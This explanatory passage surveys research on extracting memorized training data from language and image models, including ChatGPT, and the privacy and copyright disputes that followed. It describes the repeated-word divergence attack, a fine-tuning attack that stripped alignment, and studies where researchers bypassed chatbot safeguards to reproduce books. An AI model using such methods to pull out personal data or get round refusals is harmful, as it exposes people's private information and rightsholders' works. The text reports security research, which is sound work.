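The researchers searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for personal information, including names, birthdays, phone numbers, and email and street addresses. They then looked up each item in the 9-terabyte dataset. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, the details were real in 85.8% and apparently invented in the rest. One output included the email signature of a company's founder, with a phone number and email address. This check is weaker than the 50-token test because a short item such as a name is more likely to match by chance.

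To find out how much copying the dataset missed, five members of the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, and Ippolito analysed the results. The searchers found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in the dataset. They also counted near-exact copies, so gaps in the dataset may not explain the whole difference.

A Good-Turing estimate put ChatGPT's memorization at 1.5 million or more different 50-token strings, but the team advised against relying on it because the sample was small. They estimated that if ChatGPT behaved like GPT-Neo, the total would be closer to hundreds of millions of strings, or about a gigabyte of text, though nobody has extracted that much from ChatGPT.

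The standard prefix test would have missed nearly all of this. The team gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced them all under the other prompt. The gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct model completed 75%. Alignment had hidden the memorized text without removing it, so an auditor who used this test only on the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

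### Disclosure and OpenAI's response

The team gave a timeline in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour while working on another paper. On July 31 the team found that long stretches of the output matched the Pile. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, waited the customary 90 days and published on November 28.

OpenAI worked with the researchers on a remedy. ChatGPT refused when a reporter tried the attack for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. On December 4, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as a breach of its rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* pointed out that the terms did not mention repetition and prohibited only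 "automated or programmatic" extraction of data.

The researchers argued in their post that blocking the prompt did not solve the underlying problem, because ChatGPT still contained the memorized text and another prompt might extract it.

### A second attack and later models

A revised version of the study, published at the machine learning conference ICLR as *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), supports that argument. It added an attack that uses fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a model further on their own examples. This extra training undid much of the alignment. The table shows the share of 1,000 outputs that contained at least one memorized 50-token string, excluding text from the fine-tuning examples.

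| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0% | 3.71% |

The attack could also recover chosen documents. Given the start of an excerpt from a published book, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 4% of the excerpts. GPT-4 reconstructed parts of several *New York Times* articles. The researchers did not know which of the books were in OpenAI's training data, so the success rate for those books may be higher.

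The repeated-word attack did not work on GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts but rarely reproduced training data, so divergence alone does not mean that a model will reveal it. The team recovered text from only 23 training documents.

The 2025 paper also updates the original ChatGPT results. It reports 27,171 different passages extracted for the same $200, and phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of the divergent outputs. That figure is lower than the earlier 16.9% partly because it covers fewer kinds of personal information. OpenAI had blocked the original attack by then, but the researchers expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to stop without major changes to the service.

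More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports exact extraction rates of up to 22.2% from Llama 2 70B, an open model without alignment training, using a method that requires no knowledge of the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extends extraction to long copyrighted texts in commercial systems. Both papers predate the leading chatbots of late 2026, so they cannot show how readily those models leak training data.

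### Image generators

Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen generate pictures from written prompts. Both are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from images. In training, the developer takes an image x and mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. The model learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt.

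An image generator normally produces a different picture each time it starts from different noise, even with the same prompt. If many attempts produce almost the same picture, the model has probably memorized it. Ippolito and eight coauthors used this test in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) to find copies of training images.

The team chose the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. They flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. Plain grey backgrounds made some unrelated pictures look alike, so the program divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged how similar two pictures were by the pair of tiles that differed most.

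The researchers then compared the flagged pictures with the training images. An exact match would be too strict a test for images, so they measured the distance between two images, a and b, as

√(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n)

where n is the number of colour values in each image and every value lies between 0 and 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale. The team counted a distance of up to 0.15 as a copy and found 94. They also looked for near-copies by eye, which brought the paper's total to 109, although the 13 additions it describes would make 107. Most of the extracted images were photographs of a recognizable person.

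The team extracted only about 100 copies from 350,000 captions, even though it had chosen the images most likely to be memorized. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. But the search provides little evidence about images that appear there only once.

For Imagen, the team tested the 1,000 most duplicated images and extracted 23. They concluded that Imagen memorized much more than Stable Diffusion, but the two rates are not directly comparable, since the Stable Diffusion test included images with far fewer duplicates. A test of unusual images gives better evidence for their conclusion. The team extracted 3 of the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training data, and none of the 10,000 most unusual in Stable Diffusion's. Each of the three appeared only once, so deduplication would not have protected them.

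The researchers also trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. A fixed distance cutoff worked badly because different pictures of a blue sky look alike. Instead, they counted a generated picture as a copy only when it was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's 50 nearest neighbours. They found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection, among about a million generated pictures.

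### A cause of copying in Stable Diffusion

Duplication helps explain which images a model memorizes. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, studied how prompts cause the model to reproduce them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a program called CLIP to turn each prompt into 77 lists of numbers, called embeddings. CLIP learns to summarize the whole prompt in the embedding of a marker at the end of the prompt. If the prompt is short, the software repeats that marker to fill the remaining places, so the image model receives many near-copies of the summary.

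Kim and No tested 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image. When they blanked out the embeddings of the prompt's own words, the pictures still resembled the originals, with an average similarity score of 0.42, where they counted anything above 0.5 as a copy. When they kept only the words and blanked out the end marker and its repeats, the score fell to 0.04 and the pictures became incoherent. Filling the empty places with exclamation marks and blanking out the single end marker greatly reduced copying without harming picture quality.

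Exact copying also largely disappeared in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which does not repeat the end marker. That version also uses a different text encoder, so the comparison alone cannot show which change was responsible. The experiments on version 1.4 are stronger evidence because they changed only the embeddings. Kim and No noted that researchers had not yet systematically tested newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

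### Diffusion language models

Some newer language models use a similar approach for text. They start with blanks for the missing tokens and fill them in over several steps, often several at a time and in any order. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a diffusion model and an ordinary language model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. They then trained both on emails from the energy company Enron and tried to recover 3,000 email addresses from the text before each one. The ordinary model had at least an even chance of producing each of 213 addresses within 10,000 attempts, compared with 16 addresses for the diffusion model.

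The diffusion model's figure depends on the number of steps. It met that standard for none of the addresses when it filled in all the blanks at once, and reached 16 only when it filled in one token at a time. With smaller steps, the model can use the tokens it has already recovered to predict the rest. Luo and colleagues proved that, for a fixed order of filling in tokens, using smaller steps can never reduce the chance of an exact copy, provided that correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to predict.

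Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argued that this comparison underestimates the risk because Luo and colleagues had supplied only the text before each address, while a diffusion model can use text on both sides of a gap. With context on both sides, Wang and Asokan recovered up to three times as many exact passages from two larger diffusion models. Someone with a redacted document could supply both. In one test of this scenario, a diffusion model recovered 40.5% of the hidden email addresses, compared with 35.9% for an ordinary model given only the preceding text. The ordinary model did better when the attacker also used the following text to choose among its guesses.

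Wang and Asokan trained their models on the test documents five times to make sure that the models memorized some of them. Their percentages therefore show how the choice of context affects extraction, not how much a diffusion model leaks from its original training data.

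## What the findings mean for privacy and copyright

Ippolito's papers make limited claims about the harm that memorization does. In the deduplication study, Lee and colleagues used a broad definition of privacy, under which a model should reveal nothing that distinguishes its training dataset from others of the same kind. A narrower definition would cover only sensitive material such as personal identifiers. Under the broad definition, reproducing a wedding advertisement and reproducing a home address both count as leaks.

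The team counted phone numbers, common phrases and quotations from public figures alike as memorized text. They noticed that much of this text was fairly harmless but did not measure how much. They wrote that separating helpful from harmful memorization would need different research methods. In the MemFree paper, Ippolito and colleagues also did not distinguish between exposing private information and quoting a presidential speech. The percentages in these papers measure copying and can't be read as levels of harm.

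Both papers argue that even public text can raise privacy concerns. Lee and colleagues argued that a model could violate people's expectations by repeating public details about them in a surprising context. For example, a parent who puts a phone number on a school club's web page expects calls from other parents, not from strangers who got the number from a chatbot. Ippolito and colleagues made a similar point about their own experiments, which used only public datasets.

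Neither paper takes a position on copyright law. Ippolito's profile at Schmidt Sciences lists the privacy and security of language models among her research interests but does not mention copyright.

### How serious the privacy risk is

A privacy leak can be serious even if it is rare. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and then releases the model. An attacker who recovers one patient's history has harmed that patient, even if the model rarely produces such text. Carlini concedes that almost everything the team extracted from ChatGPT was dull boilerplate, but the content hardly matters for this argument, because if models repeat the kind of text they learned from, one trained on medical records can repeat medical records.

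Stout (2026) makes the opposing case in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, published by the International Center for Law and Economics, an American policy research group. Stout argues that memorization is rare and mostly affects text that is repeated or easy to predict, and reports that recent leading models reproduce about 1% to 4% of passages in standard tests. The people most at risk are those whose details appear all over the web, such as academics and journalists. A model is unlikely to reproduce a private person's details that appear only once.

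Research on repetition supports the general pattern, but some of Stout's evidence is weak. Stout gets a rate of about 0.1% from the GPT-2 study by dividing the number of passages confirmed as memorized by the total number the model generated. But the team checked only a small share of those passages, as Carlini had pointed out a year earlier. A third of the checked passages were memorized, but that would be equally wrong as a rate for everything GPT-2 writes, because the team had selected the passages that seemed most likely to be memorized.

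Stout also writes that random prompts produce little or no exact copying, but Nasr and colleagues used random prompts in 2023 to extract large amounts of copied text from every open model they tested. Stout groups phone numbers with predictable text, too. The words around a phone number are often predictable, but seven unknown digits allow ten million combinations, so a model is very unlikely to print the right ones by chance.

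Stout is more persuasive about what should count as a leak. A chatbot that describes John Doe as a lawyer in Chicago may be combining a common name, a common profession and a large city. Other personal details may come from a document the user uploaded or from a web search. If regulators treated every such statement as a leak, they would penalize developers for revealing data that the model never learned. Stout accepts that a model can also disclose a real fact in a paraphrase or translation, which a test for exact copies would miss. Memorization rates can therefore overstate or understate the harm to privacy.

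### Fine-tuning data

In another reply, Mireshghallah accepts that models leak data but calls verbatim memorization of a model's original training data "overrated" and fine-tuning data "the real risk". Both quotations come from the slides for a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization*.

Part of the evidence comes from membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. An attack's score is the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attacks on Pythia models of three sizes scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

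Mireshghallah's explanation is that original training usually includes each document only about once, among some 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning may use only 100 million tokens, but it repeats them about ten times and comes at the very end of training. It also starts from a model that is already capable, and such models leak more. Fine-tuning data can be more sensitive as well, for instance when a company uses its customers' emails.

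The low scores on membership tests are consistent with the extraction studies, because the scores are averages over ordinary passages, while extraction finds the minority that a model has memorized well. An attacker who has extracted a person's phone number from ChatGPT does not need a membership test. Fine-tuning may still be the greater danger for most private records, since those seldom appear on the public web.

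Mireshghallah, Jaydeep Borkar, Katherine Lee and others also studied a risk that a single audit would miss. They fine-tuned a model on text containing email addresses and checked at 30 points which addresses they could extract. They could not extract 177 of the addresses soon after the model trained on them, but could do so later, after it had trained on other people's addresses. The later data contained text that overlapped with the 177 addresses, such as the same first name or surname. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, the model memorized only 10 of the 177. A developer could therefore test a model, find that an address could not be extracted, and then make it extractable by training the model on other people's data.

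### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous data, so developers have a reason to show that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It said regulators must judge each case separately.

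A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

This test makes extraction research relevant to a model's legal status. A developer cannot meet it just by showing that a chatbot behaves well with ordinary prompts, because ChatGPT also looked safe until researchers asked it to repeat a word. Under the Board's test, a model can fall within data protection law before it has disclosed anything, whereas Stout, writing mainly about American law, argues that liability generally begins when a model discloses or misuses information.

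### Whether a model contains a copy

There is a similar disagreement in copyright law over whether a model that can produce a book contains a copy of it. Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, so if the model does contain one, a company may infringe by storing or distributing the model, even if no user ever asks for the book. If it doesn't, infringement depends mostly on the model's outputs, and users may bear some of the responsibility.

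Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized training data contains a copy of it. They consider a piece of training data memorized when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. This applies whether a user deliberately extracts the text, the chatbot produces it unasked, or an engineer recovers it from the parameters in some other way, because the text got into the model during training. The model was therefore already a "copy", as American copyright law uses the word, before anyone prompted it.

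On the opposing view, the model is a neutral tool that holds only statistical patterns. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed GPT-4 reproducing hundreds of words from its articles with a few scattered changes. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had misused the system to get those results. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by saying that a toothpick also "contains" the newspaper, since someone could measure it from exactly the right point, convert the length into binary and then into English, and read any article.

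Cowen's comparison fails because the person measuring the toothpick must already know the article, so all the information is in the instructions. In the *Times* examples, GPT-4 was given the beginning of an article and produced the rest. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that a model is much better at producing some texts than others, whereas a video recorder copies any programme equally well. But Cowen's objection applies to some badly designed tests, such as one in which an optimized prompt got Llama 2 13B to output a remark from years after its training.

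Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on whether the copies are lawful. Niva Elkin-Koren and coauthors also want to separate the technical and legal questions. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2026), they argue that memorization does not necessarily indicate infringement, which can also occur without it. For example, a developer who downloads a pirated book for training makes a copy even if the model never memorizes a sentence.

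### How lawyers use the research

Carlini wrote the 2025 essay because lawyers on both sides were citing the extraction papers for claims the papers do not support. The 600 memorized passages reported in the GPT-2 study were not a full count, and GPT-2 is far smaller than current models. Some people still cite the study as evidence that the best current models memorize only 600 passages out of billions.

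Defence lawyers made similar use of the image study, telling a court that only 109 of 175 million generated images were copies or near-copies. Most of the 175 million were repeat attempts at the same images, so Carlini thinks the 109 should be compared with the 350,000 images targeted. Even that comparison could mislead, because the researchers were looking for private information such as people's faces. A search for copyrighted art might have found a much higher rate, but they did not run one.

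Carlini also criticizes claims made by plaintiffs. Getty Images, a photo agency, cited the image study in a lawsuit, although none of the copied images the team found were Getty's. Programmers suing over GitHub Copilot cited the 2022 finding that larger models memorize more, and concluded that copying would increase. Carlini replies that developers may learn to build smaller models that are just as useful. The court was unpersuaded, partly because the programmers had failed to make Copilot reproduce their own code.

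In a case against the art website DeviantArt, the court refused to dismiss the artists' claims at an early stage because of the figure of 109. Carlini approves of both decisions and advises lawyers to collect their own evidence about the model and works in dispute.

### Whole books

Studies of books come closer to that kind of evidence, because they test whether specific models memorized specific works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues tested 50 books in 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. For 42% of the Harry Potter novel, it had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token excerpt.

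Results varied greatly between models and between books. An earlier Llama model of similar size reached only 4.4% for the same novel, which supports Cooper and Grimmelmann's point that memorization depends on how developers train a model. Llama 3.1 70B reached only 0.13% for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. An author therefore can't rely on a model's memorization of someone else's book.

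In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported results for commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel each system reproduced nearly word for word.

| Model | Share of the novel | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
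| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and its low figure may reflect its safeguards more than what its parameters have memorized. All four models are now out of date.

Exact matching probably understates how much of a book a model can reproduce, as the March 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction suggests. Copyright can also protect more than an author's exact words. Mireshghallah quotes a 1930 American ruling that a plagiarist must not "escape by immaterial variations", and describes CopyBench, a test of whether models reuse events and characters from 118 works of fiction. Larger models copied more. Training models to follow instructions reduced literal copying but did not always reduce the reuse of plots and characters.

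Music generators can copy a song even when the prompt contains different words, so a filter that compares text would not detect the copying. Mireshghallah's colleagues prompted the music service Suno with nonsense lyrics that sounded like well-known ones, changing "mom's spaghetti" in Eminem's "Lose Yourself" to "Bob's confetti". Suno produced songs strikingly similar to the originals in melody, rhythm and vocal style.

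### Rulings in Munich and London

Courts in Germany and England have reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights (trained parameters) contain copies. In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics and won on November 11, 2025. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were both acts of reproduction. An exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself.

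According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form. The court considered it irrelevant that the weights represent the lyrics as probabilities, because they can still be retrieved. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and held the company liable for damages. Both sides had suggested referring the case to the European Court of Justice, but the judges declined. The case then went to the Munich Higher Regional Court on appeal.

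GEMA won again in July 2026, when the Munich Regional Court ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court compared memorization in Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still holds a recognizable copy (The Freelance, 2026, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*). It found infringement in the training, the model itself, the offering of the model to the public and the songs the model generated.

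In the London case, Getty originally accused Stability AI of using its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. It dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). In a remaining claim about imports, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

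Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on November 4, 2025. She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, according to a summary on Mondaq, but held that it must still be or contain a reproduction of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion's final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025) and were the product of patterns and features learned in training.

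The Freelance says the Suno ruling directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The courts do describe models differently, but they also considered different facts. The Munich court dealt with particular songs that could be extracted from the models. Getty's argument relied on the copying that took place during training, not on recovering any photograph. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model is a copy only of the works it has memorized, so one model could contain a song while another contained none of Getty's pictures.

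The English judge's general description of the weights as holding only patterns is harder to reconcile with the extraction research. Carlini, Ippolito and their coauthors had already recovered training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. If any of those images had been at issue in the case, the judge's description would have been much harder to defend.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, and it took that argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty won on that point, Stability AI would be liable without any finding that the model had memorized a photograph.

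Developers may also be liable for what their chatbots write. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be responsible for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. If the court agrees, developers will have a reason to stop chatbots from reproducing news articles, whether or not a model's weights count as a copy.
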